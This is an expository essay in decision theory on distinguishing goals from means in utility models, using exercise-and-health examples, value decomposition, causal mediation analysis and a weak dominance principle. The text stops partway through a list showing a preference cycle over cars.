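# Telling a goal from a means in a utility model: the weak dominance principle and its limits

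## What it means to want something as a goal or as a means

Philosophers and decision theorists distinguish two ways of wanting something. An agent wants a goal for its own sake, and wants a means because it makes some goal more likely. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Nadia all exercise every morning and are all healthier for it. Ruth exercises only for her health, and would not miss it if she could be just as healthy without it. Tom loves exercise and does not care about his health. Nadia wants both, so for her exercise is both a means and a goal. All three do the same thing on an ordinary morning, so it is hard to tell their motives apart by watching them. One proposed test, the weak dominance principle, is to hold health fixed and ask whether exercise still makes a difference to the person. Judging that test first requires a way to write down how Ruth's wants differ from Nadia's.

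Health may itself be a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses almost the same example. If you ask people why it is good to exercise regularly, they will say that it promotes health. If you then ask what is good about health, some will name a further thing that health brings, and others will say that being healthy just is a good way to be. If each thing gets its value from the next, the questions have to stop somewhere, and people can differ over where. In the running example, they stop at health for Ruth and Nadia, so health is the goal, G, and exercise, M, is the property whose status is in doubt.

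### Preference, outcome and utility

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think a preference is a judgment that explains a person's choices, while many economists equate it with the choices themselves or with dispositions to choose. Ruth and Nadia make the same choice every morning, so anyone who thinks they differ must mean either that different judgments explain their choices or that they would choose differently in some other situation.

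An outcome is a description of how things turn out that states which of the properties under discussion are present. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, people have non-instrumental preferences over outcomes and instrumental preferences over acts, which they rank by the outcomes they lead to. The same property can be wanted both as a goal and as a means, as the entry's own example shows, so matching goals to outcomes and means to acts does not fully separate the two.

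A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0 for her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The umbrella is her means of staying dry, but carrying it is also a nuisance, so the description of the outcome includes whether she carries it. If the description left this out, both dry outcomes would have utility 10, and taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 10, compared with 4 for leaving it. A property can count as a goal, or as something to avoid for itself, only if it is part of how the outcomes are described.

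Her choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as on the order of the outcomes. If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility (4.4) than taking it (4). Preferences between gambles define the relative sizes of these gaps. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Bangkok is 3/4 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if they are 1 and 5.

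John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 when such numbers exist. In the summary by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences over lotteries must meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- An agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- For any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
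- Whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to the choice between them.

Many people violate the last condition when they face a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, so a utility model somewhat idealises real agents.

### Wanting something solely as a means

Someone wants m solely as a means to e if she wants both m and e, and wants m only because she believes that getting it will help her get e. This definition comes from *Unto Others* (1998), a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson on whether people ever ultimately want another person's good. Brunero (2002) quotes it in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*.

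The definition depends on what the person believes, even if the belief is false. If exercise did nothing for Ruth's health but she was convinced that it did, it would still be a pure means for her. A causal connection that plays no part in her thinking does not make anything a means. Brunero uses two examples to support this point. Alice wants her father to be healthy because his health will make her mother happy, so she wants it as a means. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and the desire itself happens to give him a warm feeling, whether or not he has any belief about the connection. Brunero concludes that the warm feeling does not reveal what Barry ultimately wants. That seems right as far as the definition goes, because its last condition concerns the person's reason for wanting m, and nothing in the example implies that Barry has such a reason.

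The word "only" matters as much as the belief, because a person can want something both for itself and as a means. Sober's example is pain, which people avoid because it hurts and also because it distracts them from whatever else they are doing. Sober and Wilson define an ultimate desire as one that a person does not have solely because its object serves some other desire, which allows for her knowing that it serves other desires too. So if Nadia can list the medical benefits of running, that is no evidence that she runs only for those benefits.

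### The four-cell table

Two properties, each present or absent, make four possible outcomes. Each gets a letter for its utility.

| | With exercise (M) | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (G) | a | b |
| Not healthy | c | d |

The rows differ only in health, and the columns differ only in exercise. The three people score the cells differently, on a scale from 0 for the worst cell to 100 for the best.

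| | a: both | b: health only | c: exercise only | d: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (exercise is a pure means) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom (exercise is the only goal) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Nadia (two goals) | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

For Ruth, a = b and c = d, so exercise makes no difference whether or not she is healthy. For Tom, a = c and b = d, so health makes no difference whether or not he exercises. Nadia gains from each property whether or not she has the other. Her 75 is like Bangkok's place on the traveller's scale. It means that she is indifferent between certain health without exercise and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of both and a 1/4 chance of neither. The equalities in Ruth's row hold on any choice of scale, since changing the zero or unit keeps equal numbers equal. But Ruth's 100 can't be compared with Tom's 100, because each scale measures one person's preferences and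 nothing in the model ties one person's unit to another's.

The table contains no probabilities, so it cannot yet explain why Ruth gets up to exercise. We also need the link, which is how much exercise raises the chance of health. Let p be the agent's subjective probability of health with exercise and q the same probability without it, and suppose that all three people put p at 0.8 and q at 0.6. Ruth's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 if she exercises and 60 if she does not. Nadia's is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 25 = 85 if she exercises and 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 0 = 45 if she does not. Tom's is 100 if he exercises and 0 if he does not, so all three exercise.

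They do so for different reasons. Tom's reason lies wholly in the table, where his utilities differ between the columns. Ruth's utilities don't differ between the columns, and she exercises only because p is larger than q. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) draws the same distinction more generally, placing the value of a means in the agent's probabilities and the value of a goal in the utilities. In Sober's definition, Ruth's wanting health means that a > c and b > d, her belief that exercise helps means that p > q, and the word "only" means that a = b and c = d. Together, these conditions imply that she wants to exercise.

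The translation replaces a claim about reasons with a pattern of comparisons. It can mislead if the outcomes omit a property that matters to Ruth. If she also ran for the company of her running club, and the outcomes left that out, a would be greater than b even though she didn't care about exercise for its own sake.

### "For its own sake" and "in itself"

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish final value, which a thing has if it is valuable for its own sake, from intrinsic value, which depends on its internal properties. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may treasure it for its own sake because of its past, which an exact copy would lack. One could object that the dress is just a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that a wish for connection may explain how the admirer came to value the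 dress without making it a means to anything, much as an untouched wilderness can keep its value for people who could never visit it. They call the inference from "for its own sake" to "in itself" "quick but invalid". The four-cell table concerns only final value, so if Tom loves his morning run because his father used to run the same route, the run is still his goal, and a still exceeds b. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubt that the value of an object such as the dress reduces to the value of some state of affairs, such as the dress's existing, and utilities attach only to states of affairs. This doubt has little force for exercise, since exercising is already part of how things turn out.

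### When the means stops serving the goal

The difference between a goal and a means matters mainly when the link between exercise and health changes. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Nadia learn that exercise helps them less than they thought, or harms them. Then p, the probability of health with exercise, falls, while the probability of health without exercise stays at 0.6. Each entry compares the expected utility of exercising with that of not exercising.

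| Probability of health with exercise (p) | Ruth | Tom | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 against 60: exercises | 100 against 0: exercises | 85 against 45: exercises |
| 0.6 | 60 against 60: indifferent | 100 against 0: exercises | 70 against 45: exercises |
| 0.4 | 40 against 60: stops | 100 against 0: exercises | 55 against 45: exercises |
| 0.2 | 20 against 60: stops | 100 against 0: exercises | 40 against 45: stops |

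Nobody's utilities change from one line to the next. Ruth loses her reason to exercise once it no longer helps, and then the smallest inconvenience will keep her at home. Nadia keeps exercising despite some harm to her health, until p drops below about 0.27. Predictions based on the three people's past behaviour would have been right about Tom and badly wrong about Ruth.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a sick sister. Her brother believes that she will survive with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. If her survival is worth 1 and her death 0, those are also the expected utilities, so he gives her the drug. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try just as hard to keep it away from her, and he would love her no less. Similarly, two people arguing about a gun ban may both want less crime and disagree only about whether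 a ban would reduce it. Evidence about crime could then lead them to agree, but not if one of them also valued the freedom to own a gun for its own sake. Yudkowsky suspects that people often cannot tell which kind of dispute they are in, because "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel alike to the person thinking them.

A person can want something as a goal and still give it up on learning of bad consequences. Yudkowsky tries out, then drops, a definition that would roughly count anything she would give up for this reason as a means. The brother would not save his sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but it does not follow that he only ever wanted her to live as a means to something else. Similarly, in the last line of the table, at p = 0.2, Nadia gives up exercise, as Ruth did long before. Nadia still wants exercise for itself, but the damage to her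 health now outweighs it.

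## How much of a property's value is its own and how much comes from the goal it promotes

Nadia, who wants exercise both as a goal and as a means, gains 40 units of utility by exercising when it raises her chance of being healthy from 0.6 to 0.8. Of that gain, 25 comes from the exercise itself and 15 from its effect on her health. For people who enjoy exercise more when they are healthy, though, more than one division is correct.

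### Why a means gets no utility of its own

In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, utility and expected utility are different types of quantity, with no conversion between them. Outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities, but nothing is assigned a separate instrumental value. Someone who wants chocolate picks up her keys to open the car, and opens the car to drive to the shop. Only the outcome in which she gets chocolate has a high utility, and the earlier steps matter because they make that outcome likely. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a planning shortcut that works as long as a step tends to lead to the goal however the agent brings that step about. The shortcut fails when the method affects whether the step leads to the goal, as when she opens the car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

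Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 and every step is certain to work. The keys, the open car and the drive are then worth 10 each, because each leads to something worth 10. If she adds these values to the value of the chocolate, she gets 40 for one bar. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, warns more generally that a sum of instrumental values over a network of events has no clear meaning, because it may count the same value more than once.

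The same mistake in a four-cell table would change what Ruth does. Exercise raises her chance of health by 0.2 and health is worth 100 to her, so exercise is worth 20 as a means. Suppose a modeller adds this 20 to both cells with exercise. Ruth's utilities become 120, 100, 20 and 0, and exercising beats staying at home by 40, twice the true margin. If exercise then stops helping, so that p falls to 0.6, Ruth should be indifferent. On the altered numbers she still prefers exercise by 20, because the modeller has counted her belief that exercise improves health as a desire for exercise itself.

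### Choosing what goes into the outcome

Double counting can also come from how we describe outcomes. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a choice between a small central flat for £800 a month and a larger suburban one for £600. A renter scores each flat for location, size and cost, and the totals are −2 for the central flat and 0 for the suburban one. She then adds scores for the commute and for how early she must get up. The totals become 0 and −2, so the central flat now scores higher. But a short commute and later mornings are a large part of what makes a location good, so she has counted the location three times.

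Schwarz's remedy is to list only the attributes that ultimately matter to her. Each gets a subvalue, which measures how much it adds to a flat's desirability while the other attributes stay fixed. A floor area of 200 square metres may have a high subvalue even though she would be sorry to learn that she was going to rent a flat that size. She would be sorry because she believes such a flat would probably be expensive and badly located, and the subvalue does not depend on those beliefs.

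Adding up subvalues makes sense only if the attributes are separable. A person's preferences are weakly separable if their choice between two flats that differ in one attribute never depends on the attributes the flats share. They are strongly separable if the same holds for flats that differ in several attributes. Someone's preferences violate strong separability if they prefer a 50-square-metre central flat to a 40-square-metre beach flat when both cost £500, but reverse this when both cost £400. According to Schwarz, Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. The theorem requires at least three attributes that matter, and two attributes need a more demanding condition. An additive model is also much simpler, since ten yes-or-no attributes require only 20 subvalues instead of a separate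 utility for each of 1,024 combinations.

Debreu's theorem concerns rankings of outcomes that are certain, whereas the numbers in a four-cell table also reflect preferences between gambles. For those numbers to be additive, exercise must add the same amount with health as without it, so that a − b = c − d. We can test this by offering a person a choice between two coin tosses. One gives her both properties or neither, and the other gives her health alone or exercise alone. Each toss gives her an even chance of health and an even chance of exercise, so she will be indifferent if the two values add up. Nadia is indifferent, since each toss is worth 50 to her.

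One can also choose what to include in the outcome by starting from the agent's reasons. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, distinguishes an event's comprehensive utility, which covers everything that would be the case if the event happened, from its intrinsic utility, which covers only what the event implies a priori. Health follows from exercise only given facts about the body, so it plays no part in the intrinsic utility of exercise. An intrinsic attitude is basic if none of the agent's other intrinsic attitudes are among her reasons for it. Weirich argues that satisfying a basic attitude therefore adds the same amount of intrinsic utility whatever else happens, and that a world's intrinsic utility is the sum of these amounts.

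His example is John, who cares only about being healthy and being wise. John will be healthy if and only if he exercises, and he will be wise whatever he does. The comprehensive utility of exercising is the intrinsic utility of health plus that of wisdom. Since John will be wise either way, he can ignore wisdom and compare his options by their consequences alone. Exercise adds nothing to the sum, so for John it is a pure means.

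When someone wants a thing both for itself and as a means, the a priori test also separates the two desires. Weirich considers a father who wants his son to do well and also gets pleasure from seeing him do well. The son's success does not imply the pleasure a priori, so the father's desire for pleasure is a reason only for his extrinsic desire that his son do well.

Basic desires do not always give additive numbers, however. In another chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes someone with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired. The four combinations have these utilities:

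| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

Admiration adds 5 when this person is free from pain and 6 when she is in pain, so on Weirich's account the list of her basic attitudes must be incomplete or wrong. One could make the numbers additive by listing a further property, such as having comfort while in pain, with a utility of 1. Weirich makes a similar move in discussing someone who wants to be the first king of Antarctica. The value of becoming king seems to depend on whether there was a king before, but the dependence disappears if we describe the consequence as becoming the *first* king.

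Schwarz suggests that separability may itself be a way to identify basic desires, because if an agent's preferences are not separable, the listed attributes do not capture all of the agent's basic desires. That seems a sensible rule for building a model, but a modeller can always restore additivity by adding combinations of attributes to the list. The value that belongs to admiration alone then depends partly on how she wrote the list.

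### Splitting the value of a means

Let V(M) be the agent's expected utility with M and V(not M) her expected utility without it. In the letters of the four-cell table,

V(M) = pa + (1 − p)c

V(not M) = qb + (1 − q)d

To separate the two sources of value, imagine a pill that does exactly as much for a person's health as exercise does. If she takes the pill and stays at home, her chance of health is p, and her expected utility is pb + (1 − p)d. Going from nothing to the pill changes only her chance of health. Going from the pill to exercise changes only whether she exercises. The gains from these two steps add up to the whole difference:

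V(M) − V(not M) = [p(a − b) + (1 − p)(c − d)] + (p − q)(b − d)

The bracketed term is the value M has of its own, which is the average of what M adds when G is present and when G is absent. The last term is the value M gains by promoting G, which is the rise in the probability of G times the value of G without M.

Suppose someone has a = 10, b = 8, c = 3 and d = 1, and her chance of health is 0.8 with exercise and 0.4 without. Exercising is worth 8.6 to her and not exercising 3.8, a difference of 4.8. Exercise adds 2 whether or not she is healthy, so 2 of the difference is its own value. The other 2.8 is its value as a means, because exercise raises her chance of health by 0.4 and health adds 7. The pill would be worth 6.6 to her, which is 2.8 more than doing neither and 2 less than exercising.

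For Ruth, the property's own share of its value is zero, because a = b and c = d. For Tom, the share from health is zero, because b = d. For Nadia, the property's own share is 25 and the share from health is 15 when p is 0.8 and q is 0.6. When p drops to 0.2, the property's own share is still 25 but the share from health is −30, so the total is −5 and she stops. The ratio of the two shares does not depend on the zero or unit of her utility scale.

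Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, start from a similar sum, in which a proposition's total utility is its intrinsic utility plus its extrinsic utility. They calculate the extrinsic part from the probabilities and total utilities of the proposition's direct effects. This assumes that the intrinsic utility of the means does not depend on which effects follow. When it does, they average the utilities of the combinations of means and effects, as pa + (1 − p)c does.

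Kusser and Spohn introduce the sum to show where it fails. To calculate how much she wants M, an agent needs to know how likely M is to bring about G. But when G is a state of mind such as enjoyment, that probability can depend on how much she wants M. They describe a woman who was miserable when she first became pregnant and happy the second time, because by then she wanted a baby. Or suppose someone would have a 0.8 chance of enjoying a new career if she preferred it to her present job, and a 0.2 chance if she did not. If enjoying the career is worth 10, not enjoying it 0, and keeping her job 5, then the career is worth 8 to her if she prefers it and 2 if she doesn't. Either preference is consistent with the values it produces, so her utilities for enjoyment and for her job do not determine which she should have. Splitting M's value into its own part and the part that comes from G therefore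 requires that the probability of G given M not depend on how much she wants M. That assumption is reasonable for exercise and health, but much less so for exercise and enjoyment.

### When the value of exercise depends on health

Someone else might enjoy exercise when she is healthy but get nothing from it when she is ill. Her utilities are a = 10, b = 6 and c = d = 0, and her chance of health is again 0.8 with exercise and 0.4 without. Exercise adds 4 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, so the two properties interact. Exercising is worth 8 to her and not exercising is worth 2.4, a difference of 5.6 to divide. There are two ways to get from 2.4 to 8 one change at a time.

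| | Chance of health 0.4 | Chance of health 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Exercise | 4 | 8 |

If she takes the pill first and then replaces it with exercise, she gains 2.4 from the better chance of health and 3.2 from the exercise. Alternatively, she could start with a kind of exercise that does nothing for her health, which adds 1.6, and then switch to the kind that helps, which adds 4. The formula for this second route is

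V(M) − V(not M) = [q(a − b) + (1 − q)(c − d)] + (p − q)(a − c)

Both sums are correct, but exercise's own share is more than half of the total in one and less than a third in the other, so there is no plain answer to whether she exercises mainly for its own sake. The two shares differ by (p − q)(a − b − c + d), which is 1.6 here. This is how much exercise raises her chance of health, times how much more exercise is worth to her when she is healthy than when she is not.

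A property's own share of the value can even change sign, depending on which probabilities we use to weight it. Suppose a man likes exercise when he is healthy (utility 10 with it, 8 without) and finds it miserable when he is ill (0 with it, 3 without). If exercise raises his chance of being healthy from 0.4 to 0.8, exercising is better for him by 3. Exercise's own share of that difference is +1 if we use his chance of health with exercise, and −1 if we use his chance without it.

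Statisticians face the same problem when they divide a treatment's effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through another variable, the mediator. The two effects can have opposite signs, as they do for Nadia when exercise harms her. In a classic example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect as the result of adding the treatment while keeping the mediator as it would have been without treatment. The natural indirect effect is the result of changing the mediator to what it would have been with treatment while withholding the treatment itself.

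If exercise is the treatment, health the mediator and utility the response, the direct effect in the example is 1.6 and the indirect effect is 2.4. These add up to 4, but the total effect is 5.6. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is giving up exercise while keeping the 0.8 chance of health. Its direct effect is −3.2, so the total effect is 2.4 − (−3.2) = 5.6. In linear models, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

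In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) follow the statistician Tyler VanderWeele in calling the disputed amount a mediated interaction. They describe the choice of where to put it as "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. With two mediators, one of which can affect the other, they find that the number of ways to divide the total effect among the four paths rises to 24. One option they discuss is to average over the divisions. For our exerciser, this would give 2.4 for exercise itself and 3.2 for its effect on health. They also recommend looking at how much the divisions vary, since an average hides this.

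A four-way decomposition, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out, keeps the interaction separate. For the exerciser with a total of 5.6, the parts are:

- 0 for what exercise adds when she is ill (c − d).
- 1.6 for the extra that it adds when she is healthy, times her 0.4 chance of health without exercise.
- 1.6 for the same extra, times the rise in her chance of health.
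- 2.4 for the better chance of health alone.

Sometimes the whole effect comes from the mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. Similarly, someone might value a piano only if she can play it, and value being able to play only if she has a piano. If she can't play now and the piano comes with lessons that are certain to succeed, the question of how much of the piano's value is its own has no useful answer.

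In less extreme cases, the right division depends on the practical question. Pearl imagines a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The manufacturer wants to remove this side effect and needs to know how well the drug would work without it. The natural direct effect answers that question. Similarly, if our exerciser finds out that exercise does nothing for her health, its remaining value is 1.6. If someone instead offers her the pill, she should turn it down unless it saves her more than 3.2 in time and trouble. Both numbers measure how much exercise is worth to her apart from its effect on her health, and I see no reason to call either the real one. Values that depend on other values in this way also create problems for the weak dominance principle.

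### Causes and symptoms

p and q can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, p is the probability the agent would give to G on learning that she has M. On the causal reading, p is the probability that G would come about if she brought M about. Richard Jeffrey's 1960s theory of utility, which Schwarz adopts in his notes, uses conditional probabilities, as the evidential reading does. Weirich assumes causal decision theory, where the weights are probabilities of what would happen if the agent took the option.

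The evidential and causal readings can give different answers when M is only a symptom of G. In a variant of Weirich's story, John doesn't know whether he is wise, and health plays no role. Wise people tend to exercise, so John would give himself a 0.8 chance of being wise if he learned that he was going to exercise, and a 0.4 chance if he learned that he wasn't. Wisdom has a utility of 10 for him, and the effort of exercising has a utility of −1. On the evidential reading, exercise's own share is −1 and its share from wisdom is (0.8 − 0.4) × 10 = 4, so he should exercise. On the causal reading, exercise does nothing to make him wise, so p = q, the share from wisdom is zero, and he should not exercise.

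Philosophers still disagree about which kind of probability should guide choice, but the causal reading is better for saying what is a means to what. In Sober and Wilson's definition, a person who wants something solely as a means believes that it will *help* her get something else. John doesn't believe that exercise will help him gain wisdom. At most he would welcome the news that he was going to exercise, much as the renter would be sorry to hear about her 200 square metres.

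Where nothing influences both M and G, the two readings usually give the same numbers. In Pearl's terms, if the effect of one variable on another is not confounded, the probability of the second after an intervention on the first equals the conditional probability. But exercise and health may well have common causes, such as a good constitution. Suppose the person with a = 10, b = 8, c = 3 and d = 1 knows that 80 per cent of people like her who exercise are healthy, against 40 per cent of those who don't. She also believes that taking up exercise would raise her own chance of health by only 0.1, and that the rest of the gap arises because people with good constitutions exercise more. Exercise's own share is still 2, because it adds 2 whether or not she is healthy. Its share as a means is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, a quarter of the 2.8 that the conditional probabilities would give.

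## The weak dominance principle: hold the goal fixed and vary the means

It takes four utilities and two probabilities to split the value of exercise into its own share and its share as a means. To find out whether exercise has any value of its own, we only need to know how a person ranks two pairs of outcomes. One pair is being healthy with exercise and being healthy without it. The other is being unhealthy with exercise and being unhealthy without it. According to the weak dominance principle, an agent values M for itself, given G, if

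a ≥ b and c ≥ d, and at least one of these is strict.

If we hold G fixed, having M is never worse for her and is sometimes better. A strict version of the principle requires a > b and c > d, so that M is better both with G and without it.

If the agent has several other goals, we have to hold all of them fixed. With three other yes-or-no goals, the table has eight rows instead of two, and M must be at least as good as its absence in every row and better in at least one.

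The person who enjoys exercise only when she is healthy (a = 10, b = 6, c = d = 0) meets the weak version but not the strict one. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz expects that if someone has a basic desire for happiness, more happiness is always a change for the better, as long as everything else they care about stays the same. By that standard, the person in the example has no basic desire for exercise as such, though she may have one for exercising in good health. The weak version is more useful for finding out whether exercise is merely a means for her, and the strict version for finding out whether she has a basic desire for it.

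Neither version settles the case of the man who likes exercise when he is healthy (utility 10 with it, 8 without) and hates it when he is ill (0 with it, 3 without). Exercise clearly matters to him apart from its effect on his health, but whether he wants it depends on whether he is healthy.

Both versions use only the order of the outcomes. Replacing the utilities with other numbers in the same order doesn't change the verdict, so we don't need to ask the agent about gambles.

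### Where the principle comes from

The principle is a reconstruction from tests that economists and philosophers have applied to particular goals, and neither its name nor its exact wording seems to come from a published source. The closest test concerns freedom of choice. In *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, Suzumura and Xu (2000) study people who may value having a choice for itself as well as for what they get by choosing. A person in their model ranks pairs, each consisting of an option and the set she picked it from. If a diner would rather pick steak from a menu than get steak as the only dish, she values choice for itself, since she eats the same steak either way.

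Suzumura and Xu also define monotonic preferences, under which picking an option from a larger set is always at least as good as picking the same option from part of that set. If a diner has monotonic preferences and strictly prefers the menu in at least one case, then having a choice is never worse for the diner and sometimes better, with the dish held fixed. This is the weak dominance principle applied to choice, although Suzumura and Xu do not call it dominance.

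In *Instrumentalism Revisited*, Sober (1999) borrows two-by-two tables from his 1998 book with Wilson to examine two goals that scientists might have, true theories and accurate predictions. To test whether truth matters for itself, he compares a true theory with a false one that predicts equally well. To test whether accuracy does, he compares two false theories, one more accurate than the other. He points out that a preference in either comparison would show that scientists have that goal, but not that they have no other. Each comparison uses only one row or column of the table. The weak dominance principle also requires checking the other row or column, in case the preference reverses there, as it does for the man who hates exercise when he is ill.

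### Why a pure means makes no difference once the goal is fixed

The principle rests on a short proof, which needs two assumptions:

- The outcomes list every goal the agent has, including anything she wants to avoid for itself.
- Any two outcomes that agree on every goal have the same utility.

Suppose M is not one of her goals. Then the outcome with both G and M matches the outcome with G alone on every goal, so a = b. The outcome with M alone likewise matches the outcome with neither, so c = d. So if a differs from b, or c from d, she must care about M for itself. If she strictly prefers to have M in one row and either prefers it or is indifferent in the other, she wants it for itself.

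The probabilities p and q do not appear in the proof. Ruth wants to exercise because she believes that it makes health more likely, but in an outcome that already includes health, that belief gives her no reason to prefer exercise. According to the swamping thesis, a similar claim in epistemology, a property that is valuable only as a means to some further good adds no value when that good is already present. For example, if justification is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, a justified true belief is no better than an unjustified true belief.

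It is hard to deny that outcomes which agree on every goal have the same utility, because a difference that mattered to the agent without affecting any of her goals would itself be a goal. The assumption that the list is complete is much stronger. Suzumura and Xu repeat an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone you barely know invites you to tea. You would rather accept than go home. But if he offers you a choice between tea and some heroin and cocaine, you go home because of what the offer reveals about him. The tea is the same in both cases, so if the outcomes list only what you drink and how much choice you had, and leave out the kind of company you keep, you seem to dislike choice for its own sake. Gaps like this are one way the principle can give a wrong answer.

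A complete list may become incomplete over time. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) models preferences as depending on the "motivationally salient" properties of the alternatives, so they may change as new properties become salient. If Ruth begins to notice how pleasant the park is in the early morning, a may come to exceed b for her, even though her beliefs about health have not changed. The test shows what she values when she makes the comparison, which need not be why she started running.

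### Four verdicts

The first three people in this table are Ruth, Tom and Nadia, with the same utilities as before. The fourth is a patient deciding whether to take an unpleasant medicine. Each entry compares having M with not having it.

| | With the goal (a against b) | Without the goal (c against d) | Verdict on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (exercise) | 100 against 100 | 0 against 0 | Pure means |
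| Tom (exercise) | 100 against 0 | 100 against 0 | Valued for itself |
| Nadia (exercise) | 100 against 75 | 25 against 0 | Valued for itself |
| Patient (medicine) | 9 against 10 | −1 against 0 | Disliked in itself |

Ruth is indifferent in both rows. But she wants to exercise when it makes health more likely, so exercise must be a means for her. Indifference in both rows alone would not show this, because she would also be indifferent to something that had no effect on her health and that she didn't care about.

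Tom and Nadia get the same verdict, although exercise is Tom's only goal and one of two for Nadia. To tell them apart, we have to hold exercise fixed and vary health instead. Tom is then indifferent to health, while Nadia prefers to be healthy whether or not she exercises, so health is a goal only for her.

For the patient, recovering without the medicine has a utility of 10, recovering with it 9, staying ill without it 0, and staying ill after taking it −1. The medicine lowers her utility by 1 whether or not she recovers, so she wants to avoid it for itself. But she believes she has a 0.8 chance of recovery if she takes it and a 0.1 chance if she does not. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not taking it has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. She therefore takes it, and would do so even if it tasted much worse. The medicine's own share of the difference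 of 6 is −1, and its share as a means is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

When she takes the medicine, she is choosing between two gambles that differ in her chance of recovery as well as in whether she takes it. Someone who saw her take it every morning, and knew nothing about her illness, might conclude that she liked it. In the test, she instead compares outcomes in which her health is the same.

### From goals to choices, and from choices to goals

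Dominance is more familiar as a rule of choice. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) describes someone who first works out which attributes of the options matter most to him, which the paper calls core attributes. If one option is better than another in some core attributes and worse in none, he chooses it. A car buyer might care most about price, durability and fuel consumption. If two cars last equally long and use the same amount of fuel, he buys the cheaper one. The paper distinguishes dominance, which requires the option that wins this comparison to be better overall, from weak dominance, which requires it only to be at least as good.

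The buyer knows his goals and uses dominance to rank the cars, whereas in a diagnosis we know how someone ranks the outcomes and want to find his goals. The rankings in a diagnostic table have to come from the person's own choices or judgments, because filling them in with the rule of choice would be circular. A modeller who assumes that exercise is a goal, writes down a > b and c > d for that reason, and then reports that exercise passes the test has learned nothing about the person.

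The rule of choice gives no answer when one car is cheaper and the other is more durable. In such cases, Pattanaik and Xu's buyer lets his wife's preferences about colour influence him. This seems harmless, but they prove that it can't be combined with dominance if his preferences are to be both transitive and continuous. (Continuity here means roughly that if he prefers one car to another, he still does after a small enough change to either.)

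Suppose his wife likes red. He prefers a cheap red car to a durable blue one, and a durable red car to a cheap blue one. Now cut the price of the cheap blue car a little and make the durable red car slightly less durable. If the changes are small enough, he still prefers the durable red car to the cheap blue one. His preferences then form a circle:

- He prefers the cheap red car to the durable blue car, because of the colour.
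- He prefers the durable blue car to the altered durable red car, because it is more durable and no worse in any other core attribute.
- He prefers the altered durable red car to the altered cheap blue car, because of the colour.
- He prefers the altered cheap blue car to the cheap red car, because it is cheaper and no worse in any other core attribute.

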